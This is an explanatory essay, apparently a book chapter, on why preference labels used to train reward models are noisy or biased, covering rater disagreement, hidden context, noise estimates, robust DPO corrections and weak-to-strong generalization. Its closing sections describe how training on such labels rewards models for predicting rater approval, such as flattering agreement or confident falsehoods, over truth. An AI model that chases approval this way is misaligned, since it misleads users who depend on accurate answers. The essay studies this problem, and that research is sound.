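Plain mistakes are concentrated in the pairs where every reward model scores the rejected reply higher. These pairs make up only 7% of the dataset, so their mistaken labels can't exceed about 5% of the whole, though other groups probably contain some too. Mistakes accounted for almost none of the pairs on which the lab members disagreed with one another. This is partly a result of the method, because a label counted as a mistake only when the lab members could argue that the rejected reply was better, and on these pairs they couldn't agree.

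Reward models learn from preference data, including datasets such as UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 supplied the scores, so they aren't an independent standard of truth either. Still, the more reward models agreed with a label, the more often the lab members did, so the models were detecting something that people also see.

### When neither answer is acceptable

In the burglary example, the user asks whether to go late at night. One reply discusses when neighbours are alert, and the other warns that he would have to be very quiet. Anthropic's rater had to choose one anyway. If 70 of 100 raters chose the first, the Bradley-Terry formula would put it 0.85 points ahead, the same gap as for two excellent replies with that split. The reward model can therefore learn from this pair which burglary advice people prefer, but not whether a refusal would be better. It can learn that from other pairs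 in which raters preferred a refusal to advice, so the damage depends on how often raters see an acceptable reply beside a bad one.

A forced choice can also make agreement look like disagreement. If three raters all think both replies are bad and each pick one arbitrarily, their labels will often conflict. The lab members agreed with one another more on the harmlessness pairs than on the helpfulness pairs, and Yeh and colleagues suggest this is because the members readily agreed when both replies were bad. The reward models can't mark both replies as bad, and all eight matched the original label on only 22% of the harmlessness pairs, compared with 42% of the helpfulness pairs.

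Adding a tie option to the form helps only if training uses the tie ratings. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a leading reward model on pairs that most raters had called a tie. On average, the model gave the reply it scored higher a 76% chance of winning, not far below the 84% it gave on pairs where raters agreed on a winner.

### One word, several questions

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, distinguishes the quality a researcher wants to measure from the question used to measure it. Averaging people's answers makes sense only if the question measures that quality in the same way for everyone, a property called measurement invariance. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that "helpful" may lack this property. One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. The first rater would choose the reply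 to the café owner about the rent, and the second would choose the one that praises her vision.

Researchers can interview raters about how they understood the question, since repeating it won't reveal differences in interpretation. They can also compare groups of people who otherwise answer alike and look for a question on which the groups differ, a method called differential item functioning. That requires several questions about the same quality and a record of who answered them, which many preference datasets lack. A simpler check would be to ask which reply is more informative and, separately, which is kinder. If two raters who disagreed about which reply was more helpful agree on both of these questions, they probably disagreed at least partly because they understood "helpful" differently.

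Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. If people want different things, a developer might build a model that adapts to each user, but if they read the question differently, the developer should improve the question. The two causes can be hard to separate, though. A rater may read "helpful" as "supportive" because she mainly wants support from a chatbot. A stricter definition would then make her label match the other raters' but hide a real difference in what she wants.

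### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how far training and detailed instructions reduce this kind of ambiguity in mental health. Four language models each answered 90 invented messages from people with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, giving 360 responses. After a 90-minute session of practice and discussion, three psychiatrists independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a written description of each score.

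They agreed poorly on all eight. The researchers' main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in single ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters and other error. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The results ranged from 0.30 for active listening to 0.09 for boundaries, or how clearly a response stated the limits of what an AI can offer.

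One psychiatrist, rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on boundaries. Rater A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. According to the interviews, they disagreed because C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. A was satisfied if a response didn't present itself as therapy and suggested professional help. Their average score for those 163 responses is 3, which matches neither standard.

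Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that more training could not resolve without making someone give up a defensible clinical view. That is plausible if the question is whether an AI should always give the reminder. But whether a response contains one is a matter of fact, and the rubric seems to have let A and C answer different questions under one heading. If a form recorded that fact separately, the developer would have to decide openly how much it should count.

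The low correlations also overstate the problem for preference data, because this measure counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If C always scored one point below A, they would still choose the same reply from any pair. But a constant difference in strictness doesn't explain the disagreement on the boundaries factor, where C gave nearly every response the same score and so didn't make the distinctions that A did.

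Jafari and colleagues emphasise that experts disagreed most where safety matters most. The pattern is real but modest, with average deviations of about 0.60 points for responses involving hallucinations or suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for those involving ADHD. The paper also describes the two harm scales in opposite ways, once with 5 as the best score and once with 5 as the most harmful, so it is unclear whether C found the responses unusually dangerous or unusually safe. And because each of the three psychiatrists rated every response only once, there is no way to tell how often a psychiatrist would disagree with herself. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the gaps, however, because they ran in a consistent direction. Across all ratings, A scored higher than C 52% of the time and lower only 15%.

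### Disagreement without a mistake

Two people can also understand a question in the same way, judge both replies accurately and still choose differently. Zhang and colleagues studied how often this happens in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both replies in each of about 12,000 pairs. Raters favoured opposite replies in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference.

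The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements into ten causes, and a pair could have more than one. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, raters disagreed over whether a 356-word or a 53-word reply was better. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and unclear requests to 20% and 22%. In one unclear request, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One reply described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt. Errors in the replies contributed to 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over three-quarters of disagreements involve style or an unclear request, and that most reflect individual taste.

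This complicates the earlier finding that raters reward length. They may do so on average, but individuals often disagree about how long a reply should be, so preferring the longer one isn't always a bias.

The causes of disagreement are less certain than the rates, because researchers assigned the causes and agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). Length is an easy cause to name, since most pairs of replies differ somewhat in length. Nobody asked the raters to judge the same pairs again, so some apparent differences in taste may be non-attitudes, meaning answers from raters who had no real preference.

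Developers often keep only the majority's choice before training, which removes any record of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 labels to predict scores from 1 to 5. The model scored the two replies in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed, and still 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other. The public release of HelpSteer2 also left out the most disputed pairs, so a developer using it would have seen less disagreement than there was.

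### One score for two groups

A reward model that gives every answer a single score can't represent two groups who want opposite things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is or which instructions she was following.

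Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer thorough ones. A developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair of answers from a set of three: a short one, a thorough one and a rambling version of the thorough one.

| Share of raters | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Short | Thorough | Rambling |
| 40% | Thorough | Rambling | Short |

Sixty percent of raters prefer the short answer to each of the others. But all raters prefer the thorough answer to the rambling one, which raises the thorough answer's score. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put the thorough answer 0.3 points above the short one, which predicts that 58% of raters prefer the thorough answer when only 40% do. The scores describe neither group of raters, since 60% always pick the short answer over the thorough one and the rest never do. If the developer removes the rambling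 answer, the short one scores highest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this happens in general. With unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which is the average share of votes an answer would win against each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an option can beat every rival head to head and still not come first under this rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that real reward models are trained on only a sparse sample of comparisons and must generalise from it, so they follow the rule only approximately.

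Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the raters who like short answers all claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the thorough one, they would lower the thorough answer's score, and the short answer would rank first.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. In their example, 80% of users are too well off to qualify and lose 1 unit of benefit each because they find the information slightly annoying, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. Including the information brings an average benefit of 3.2 units, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. They proved that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it receives.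 Training does rank answers correctly if the hidden context, such as a user's income, acts like random error that affects every answer in the same way. They also warn that giving more weight to the strongest preferences would favour people with extreme views.

HH-RLHF contains hidden context by design. Raters labelled half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which standard applied to each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The combined model recognised helpful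 answers 68% of the time and preferred the harmful answer on 25% of the jailbreaks. This conflict would arise even if both sets of raters followed their instructions perfectly.

### How noisy public datasets are

Research on faulty labels often describes all of these problems as noise and estimates how much of it a dataset contains. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF is noisy, or 125,334 of 321,600 items. Its estimates are 48% for SHP, which is based on Reddit votes, but 6% for UltraFeedback, 4% for HelpSteer and 1% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

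They used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model trained on other parts of the same data confidently predicts a different one. A flag therefore shows that a label is unusual given the rest of the data. The rater may have made a mistake, but she may also belong to a minority, have read the instructions differently or have noticed an error that most people miss. The program can also overlook systematic error. If most raters favour confident answers, the model learns to expect that, and the program is most likely to flag raters who checked the facts and chose a less confident answer.

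The 39% figure may also be too high because Pan and colleagues' method judges each answer without the one it was compared with. The 321,600 items are exactly twice the number of pairs in HH-RLHF's training set, so they apparently split each pair into one "good" answer and one "bad" one. If a rater correctly prefers a weak answer to a terrible one, the weak answer is marked as good, and the program may flag that label as an error even though the comparison was right. This may also explain part of the gap between datasets, since the three with low estimates contain a separate rating for each answer, whereas HH-RLHF contains only choices. Human error is a less likely explanation, because people also labelled HelpSteer.

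Yeh and colleagues found that 26% of HH-RLHF labels conflicted with the judgment of most of the eight reward models. Their check at least compared the two replies with each other, but it too counts disputes and pairs of equally bad replies along with mistakes. None of these figures measures the share of labels that differ from what raters wanted. Pan and colleagues describe the flagged items only as potentially noisy. To test their method for handling noise, they treated the original labels in the three cleaner datasets as correct and artificially flipped some of them.

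### Fatigue and working conditions

Many papers, including Pan and colleagues', list fatigue as a cause of bad labels, but there is little direct evidence of how raters' condition affects their preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) treats the effect as a hypothesis and sets out how to test it. The paper suggests that raters under prolonged strain may come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

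Strain could push many raters the same way, because they often share an employer, a schedule and a stream of disturbing material. If it affected each rater differently, it would only add random error. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more soothing reply. The total vote then shifts by $0.2 \times 0.15$, or 3 points, which turns an even split into 53 to 47, a score gap of 0.12. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would not remove that gap.

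Raters who work under shared conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

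Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material under heavy quotas, often with little support. Some preference raters may work for the same contractors or see similar material, but public sources don't show how many do or whether it changes their labels.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters should prefer unconditional support more strongly as their total exposure to distressing material grows. The other four concern the finished models, whose replies should, for example, become more soothing on prompts about grief or loneliness but not on neutral ones, and offer more reassurance before suggesting help. These four would be weak evidence even if they came true, since a company might have made its chatbot warm on purpose. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over a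 session and over the months, once researchers had allowed for changes in topics, models and instructions.

Testing the prediction about exposure requires records of who rated what and when. AI companies and their contractors hold these records, and outsiders generally can't see them. Even the records could be misleading, because the raters who see the most distressing material may also get different tasks. A controlled experiment could separate the effect of exposure from the effect of the task by comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, though Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that it would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

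## Which errors a learning algorithm can correct

The fourth premise is that any errors left in the labels are of a kind the learning method allows for, which in practice means random errors. Suppose 80% of raters truly prefer answer A to answer B, and one label in five flips at random through misclicks or inattention. A then gets $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$, or 68% of the labels. It still ranks first, but its lead under the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.75.

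More generally, if a share $p$ of raters prefer A and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flip, A's share of the labels is

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p, \quad\text{so}\quad p' - \tfrac12 = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

Random errors that flip fewer than half of the labels move the expected split between two responses towards 50-50 but don't change which response is ahead. With enough labels, a learning algorithm can reliably detect even a small lead.

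Extra labels don't correct systematic error. If all the raters want a true answer, 70% of them may still choose a confidently stated false one. In that case, 100 labels would estimate the 70% share to within about 9 percentage points and 10,000 labels to within about 0.9 points, but neither estimate would show that the majority is wrong.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows how often labels flip can undo the shrinkage. Let $\ell_A$ be the penalty that DPO adds for a label favouring A, and $\ell_B$ the penalty for a label favouring B. Training should add $\ell_A$ whenever a rater truly prefers A, but the developer sees only the label, which may have flipped. So we look for corrected penalties $c_A$ and $c_B$ that come to the right amount on average:

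$$(1-\varepsilon)\,c_A + \varepsilon\,c_B = \ell_A, \qquad \varepsilon\,c_A + (1-\varepsilon)\,c_B = \ell_B.$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$c_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_A - \varepsilon\,\ell_B}{1 - 2\varepsilon},$$

and the same expression with A and B exchanged for $c_B$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed this correction. With a flip rate of 20%, $c_A$ is $1.33\,\ell_A - 0.33\,\ell_B$. Adding up the corrected penalties for 68 labels favouring A and 32 favouring B gives exactly $80\,\ell_A + 20\,\ell_B$, which is what training would have computed from error-free labels.

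An older fix, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it, giving $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_A + \varepsilon\,\ell_B$. On the same 100 labels, the model then fits a 61 to 39 split, which is further from the truth than the raw labels. This protects against overconfidence but doesn't recover the true preference. When Chowdhury and colleagues flipped labels in two datasets, film reviews and Anthropic's chatbot comparisons, their version performed better than both ordinary and conservative DPO.

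The correction has a price, because it magnifies the chance variation in the labels along with the signal. Chowdhury and colleagues proved, for a simplified class of language models, that the error in what the model learns is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $n$ the number of labels. To keep this limit where it would be without flips, a developer needs about 3 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%. At 50% the formula divides by zero, as it should, since the labels are then coin tosses.

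The developer also needs a value for the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that it is known, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data held back from training. A 68-32 split in the labels is equally consistent with an 80-20 preference with a fifth of the labels flipped and a 68-32 preference with no flips.

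A single error rate also describes real raters poorly, because they make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Suppose labels flip 5% of the time on easy pairs and 35% of the time on hard ones, and the developer corrects everything for the average of 20%. A true 80-20 preference then becomes 95-5 on the easy pairs and 65-35 on the hard ones. This distorts the scores but leaves the rankings intact. The result is worse for the confident falsehood, where 70% of the labels are wrong. The correction treats some of the 30% that are correct as noise and raises the falsehood's share to 83%.

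### When error rates vary from pair to pair

Several newer methods try to estimate the reliability of each label separately. Pan and colleagues, whose noise estimates appear in the previous section, argue that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more errors, and that methods assuming a single error rate don't account for this. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) modifies DPO to estimate a flip probability for every pair. A pair with a probability of one half has no influence on training, and above one half, training pushes towards the answer the rater rejected. This could in principle correct the 70% majority's wrong labels, but only if the method has information that labels on such pairs are usually wrong.

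Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, take the idea furthest. They give each label a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and set the probability of seeing that label at

$$w\,P + (1-w)(1-P),$$

where $P$ is the probability, according to the model, that the true preference matches the label. A weight of 1 means full trust, one half means that the label is uninformative, and 0 means that it is reversed. Training starts with ordinary DPO. It then lowers the weight of labels that strongly contradict the fitted model, fits the model again with the new weights, and repeats. Labels that agree with the model, or contradict it only mildly, keep their full weight. When Luo and colleagues flipped between 10 and 30% of the labels used to train a language model, its success rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels grew, and it even beat ordinary DPO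 trained without the added flips.

The method works because most labels are right. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, the formula fits equally well if every label is reversed and every weight $w$ becomes $1 - w$. Starting from the ordinary DPO solution builds in the assumption that labels are mostly trustworthy. When most raters share a bias, the method therefore lowers the weight of labels from the few raters who avoided it. Cleanlab, the program from the previous section that flags unusual labels, has the same flaw.

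Pan and colleagues' own method has a similar weakness. It compares each label with those on texts of similar meaning and discards the fixed share of labels that fit worst. This is a sensible way to catch a careless rater whose judgement clashes with twenty others on nearly identical answers. But if the twenty others share a bias, the method discards the label of the one rater who doesn't.

Flipped labels are also harder to detect when two answers have similar scores. Luo and colleagues show that someone judging whether a label was flipped would be wrong 27% of the time at a score gap of 1 and about 5% of the time at a gap of 3, even if they knew the exact gap and knew that half of all labels were flipped. But training can work without finding every flipped label, as long as the wrong labels don't form a pattern of their own.

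### What happens when researchers corrupt the labels

Wu, whose participants mostly overlooked swapped answers, also measured how much random error a reward model can tolerate. The experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu randomly flipped 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the training labels, left the test labels unchanged, and trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

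Flipping labels reduced the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers much more than it reduced accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the chosen answer higher. The gap fell by half once about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. Developers usually check accuracy, so Wu concludes that serious corruption could pass unnoticed.

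Under the Bradley-Terry formula, flipping 16% of labels should roughly halve the score gaps, from 3 to about 1.4 and from 2 to about 1.1, without changing any ranking. A developer can make up for much of that by raising the optimisation strength $k$, since only the product of $k$ and the score gap matters for the finished model. Raising $k$ can't repair a changed ranking, though, and some rankings did change. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's ranking reversed on 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by less than a point because many of these reversals corrected rankings that had disagreed with the test labels.

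Random errors in the labels also led to partly systematic errors in the scores. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. A plausible reason is that length is easy for a small model to detect, so the model can still learn to use it when the noise hides subtler qualities. Even with half of the labels flipped, which leaves nothing to learn, the scores tended to rise with length, though they were all close together.

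Wu also compared flipping 30% of the labels on the closest pairs with flipping the same number on the clearest pairs. Flipping the clearest pairs left most of the signal in place, but flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. In the smaller model, flipping the closest pairs reversed the preference on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% that resulted from flipping half of all labels at random. This matters because raters are most likely to make mistakes on the closest pairs.

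The comparison exaggerates the danger, though. Wu flipped every label in the chosen group, so every close pair was mislabeled. Raters who can't tell two answers apart would guess, and get about half the labels right. The result suggests instead that a consistent bias on close calls can do great harm even if raters judge all the clear cases correctly. A weakness for length or a confident tone could be such a bias.

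Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of the original labels were already wrong, so the total error rates were higher than the share of flipped labels. Commercial reward models typically have 7 billion parameters or more, and if the trend from the smaller to the larger model continues, they will tolerate more noise than either model.

### Graded labels under noise

The results in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) look more reassuring. The paper trains reward models on labels that also record how much better one answer is, on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. Its method learns how large a score gap each grade stands for, rather than fixing the gaps in advance. With the original labels, it made 282 errors on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 433 for a Bradley-Terry model that used only the direction of each label. So the strength of a preference, which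 developers often discard, contains useful information.

In one of two robustness tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted the labels by moving them one step up or down the scale. Accuracy barely changed, even when they moved every label. They call this "systematic" noise and say the learned grades absorb it. But each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors did not favour either direction and were random in the sense relevant here. A one-step move also cannot reverse a preference, since at most it turns "slightly better" into a tie.

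They also replaced labels with random grades. Three of the seven grades favour the other answer, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of the preferences.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
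| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with a quarter of the labels replaced matches the baseline, which is true on RM-Bench, a second standard test, but accuracy on RewardBench dropped by about 4 points. At similar reversal rates of around 20%, their model lost 8.6 points on one test and 2.5 on the other, while Wu's smaller model lost 2.5. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Afsharrad and colleagues measured accuracy, which Wu also found robust, and didn't report changes in the score gaps. They also didn't train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the corrupted labels, so their experiment can't show that graded labels withstand noise better than simple choices.

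Both studies are mainly evidence about random error, and they support the defenders of RLHF on that point. Reward models can learn a fairly good ranking even when a fifth of the labels are wrong. But neither study corrupted labels in favour of a particular kind of answer across the whole dataset, as might happen if raters preferred flattery or confident prose.

### Making use of irrational choices

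Systematic errors are harder to average away than random ones, but a developer who understands them can predict them. Suppose a rater's bias towards length adds exactly 1 point to how she scores the longer of two answers, and she picks each answer half of the time. A reward model that doesn't account for the bias scores the two answers equally, while a developer who knows about it can infer that the shorter answer is 1 point better.

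Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how far this idea holds. They simulated people with known preferences and various biases, such as short-sightedness or too much optimism, and had an algorithm infer the preferences from the people's behaviour. They needed simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check the algorithm's inferences.

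When the algorithm had a correct model of the bias, irrational people often revealed more about what they wanted than perfectly rational ones. In one simulation of merging into traffic, a driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever she cares about, so her driving gives almost no evidence about which of four sets of preferences she has. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if she cares little about speed but swerves off the road to overtake if she cares about it a lot, so watching her removes half of the uncertainty.

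Random error can be informative because a learning algorithm can infer the size of a score gap from a split vote but not from a unanimous one.

The advantage disappears when the model of the bias is wrong. This mismatch between how people choose and how the learning method assumes they choose is called misspecification. Chan and colleagues had the algorithm treat biased people as if they made only random errors, and made them more often when the options were closer in value. RLHF relies on the same assumption. The algorithm's conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person in a simple grid world walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further away. An algorithm that assumes she sees both concludes that she values the small one almost as much as the large one.

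In experiments by Chan and colleagues, an approximate model of the bias was often good enough. The algorithm usually did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength, than when it assumed random error. But the experiments used small artificial worlds in which each person had one bias, chosen by the researchers. Real raters have many biases at once, and the right model of a rater is also disputable. For example, a rater who favours long answers may be biased towards length or may want the detail.

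### Adjusting the rationality parameter

A more modest approach keeps the standard formula and adjusts only the rationality parameter $\beta$. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated $\beta$ from data instead of setting it to 1. Researchers can normally infer only the product of $\beta$ and the score gap from people's choices, so the team added a calibration stage in which people pursued an assigned goal. Because the team knew the goal, they could infer $\beta$ from the mistakes people made.

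In simulations, fitting $\beta$ improved what the algorithm learned from people who were short-sighted and from people who judged an experience by its most intense moment, but not from people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how well a $\beta$ fitted for one goal carries over to others. The fitted value stayed about the same across goals for short-sighted people but varied for optimists. Even where fitting helped, it often worked much less well than a correct model of the bias.

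They also found that assuming too much rationality does more harm than assuming too little. If A is 1 point better and a rater picks B by mistake, the formula gives that choice a probability of 27% when $\beta$ is 1, but 0.7% when $\beta$ is 5. At the higher value, a few mistakes are enough to make the true preference look almost impossible. A study with seven people gave similar results. Fitting $\beta$ helped when the participants had to steer through a grid with slippery controls, but made little difference when they compared two routes, which they did almost perfectly.

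With a lower $\beta$, the algorithm assumes that raters make more mistakes, but not which answer those mistakes favor. If 70% of raters choose the confident falsehood over the truth, the algorithm scores the falsehood 0.85 points higher when $\beta$ is 1 and 1.7 points higher when $\beta$ is one half. The falsehood scores higher at any positive $\beta$, so a single $\beta$ for all labels can't correct the majority's mistake.

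### Discounting labels that look biased

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by giving each label its own $\beta$. An AI judge estimates the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and a higher probability gives the label a lower $\beta$.

Horter and colleagues used questions that people predictably get wrong. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. One set of questions had 205 covering 8 biases, and another, CogBias, had about 29,000 covering 29 biases. The researchers turned each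 question into a choice between a correct and a biased answer.

Horter and colleagues simulated human raters for these pairs by giving each question three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. In the CogBias experiment, a label gets a $\beta$ of 0.95 if the judge assigns it a 30% probability of reflecting bias, and 0.05 if the judge assigns it 50%. Three suspicious labels can therefore count for less than one trusted label.

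They trained a reward model on the weighted labels and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. Before this training, the language model correctly answered 42.4% of the CogBias test questions.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with $\beta$ = 1 for every label | Correct answers with adjusted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

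Standard training with three biased labels for every correct one nearly eliminated the model's ability to answer correctly. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for every label made no real difference, as expected if a uniform $\beta$ can't reverse a majority. The adjusted version did better than the untrained model even with five biased labels for every correct one. On the smaller set, it answered 49% of questions correctly, against about 10% for standard training. Its lead over the untrained model there wasn't statistically significant, with only 21 test questions.

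The improvement came from knowledge the labels didn't contain. Horter and colleagues write that the system learned "without structured heuristics or privileged information about the bias", but the judge had already learned about these biases elsewhere. On the smaller set, the judge told the biased answer from the correct one 98% of the time. On CogBias, a weaker judge got the direction backwards for some biases, and the researchers corrected it using 20 annotated examples of each. They also tuned the weighting using answers known to be correct.

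Two further results show how much depended on the judge. On the smaller set, setting $\beta$ according to whether the question tends to provoke bias, regardless of which answer the rater chose, produced a model that answered only 9.4% of questions correctly. This was no better than standard training, because the influence of all four labels on a question fell together and the biased majority still outweighed the rest. On CogBias, the gain over standard training exceeded 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge recognised at least 85% of the time, but was at most 1 point for the four biases on which the judge did little better than chance.

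If the judge is this good, a developer could skip the raters and ask it directly which answer is better. Horter and colleagues didn't test this, so it is unclear what the human labels add. The method seems most useful where the judge can recognise a bias but can't settle the question itself. It would also be much harder to apply to ordinary chatbot answers, because a request for comfort, unlike the Linda problem, has no correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they override people's choices only where long-running psychological research has found those choices to be less rational.

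### When the student outperforms its teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) provides the strongest counterexample to the claim that flawed data produces a flawed model, and Horter and colleagues cite it in support of their method. Strong language models trained on labels from much weaker models, errors included, regularly outperformed those weaker models, which couldn't happen if they learned every error in the labels. When a model roughly as capable as GPT-2 supplied the labels for standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap between that model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

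A student can surpass its supervisor because it learns a pattern that accounts for most of the labels instead of memorising them one by one. Say a supervisor marks 70% of sums correctly and gets the other 30% wrong for no discernible reason. For a student that already understands arithmetic, "choose the correct sum" is the simplest pattern that fits, and following it makes the student right every time. Another supervisor might also mark 70% correctly but be wrong about every sum with more than four digits. A student that learns this pattern will also get every long sum wrong, so it won't surpass her.

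So the student can correct the supervisor's errors only if it already has some grasp of the right answer, usually from earlier training on unlabelled text, and if those errors are harder to learn than the truth. Because of the first condition, this correction, like Horter and colleagues' judge, draws on knowledge from outside the labels.

Prior knowledge isn't enough without the second condition. The language model in Horter and colleagues' experiment could answer 42% of the questions before training, but only 1.8% after learning from labels that were right 25% of the time. Training amplified the majority of the labels, as it also does when a student surpasses a supervisor who is usually right. Their student also didn't clearly surpass the AI judge. The judge picked out the biased answer in 82% of CogBias pairs, and the adjusted model answered 54 to 83% of questions correctly, depending on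 how biased the labels were.

Preference data seems to be one of the harder cases. When Burns and colleagues had weak models teach strong ones to predict which chatbot reply people prefer, the strong models closed only about a tenth of the gap between their weak teachers and strong models trained on the human labels. They also warned that their experiments may overstate how well the method works, because a strong model can have difficulty imitating a weak model's mistakes, while future models will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes. Some of the errors in earlier sections look easy to learn. "Prefer the reply that agrees with the user" is a simpler rule than "prefer the reply that is true", and a model trained on much of the internet has seen many examples of people rewarding agreement. A more capable student will be better at working out both what is true and what raters will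 approve of, but wherever the two conflict, training on the labels rewards predicting approval.

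## Why judgements alone cannot separate preference from error

Labels would favour answer A over answer B 60% of the time if everyone preferred A and judged correctly 60% of the time, or if everyone preferred B and judged wrongly 60% of the time. Collecting more labels would not help a developer tell these two cases apart, because every possible set of labels is equally likely in both. If she initially thought the first case nine times as likely as the second, she should still think so after a million labels.

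This is a problem of identifiability, which is the question of whether data, however plentiful, could ever single out the right explanation from its rivals. Many other worlds also produce 60% of labels for A:

| Share of people who prefer A | How often people judge correctly | Labels for A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 75% | 60% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 20% | 33% | 60% |
| 0% | 40% | 60% |

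Random errors leave the ranking intact, as the previous section showed, but only if they flip fewer than half of the labels. If people are wrong more often than right, the ranking reverses, and the labels alone can't show whether this has happened.

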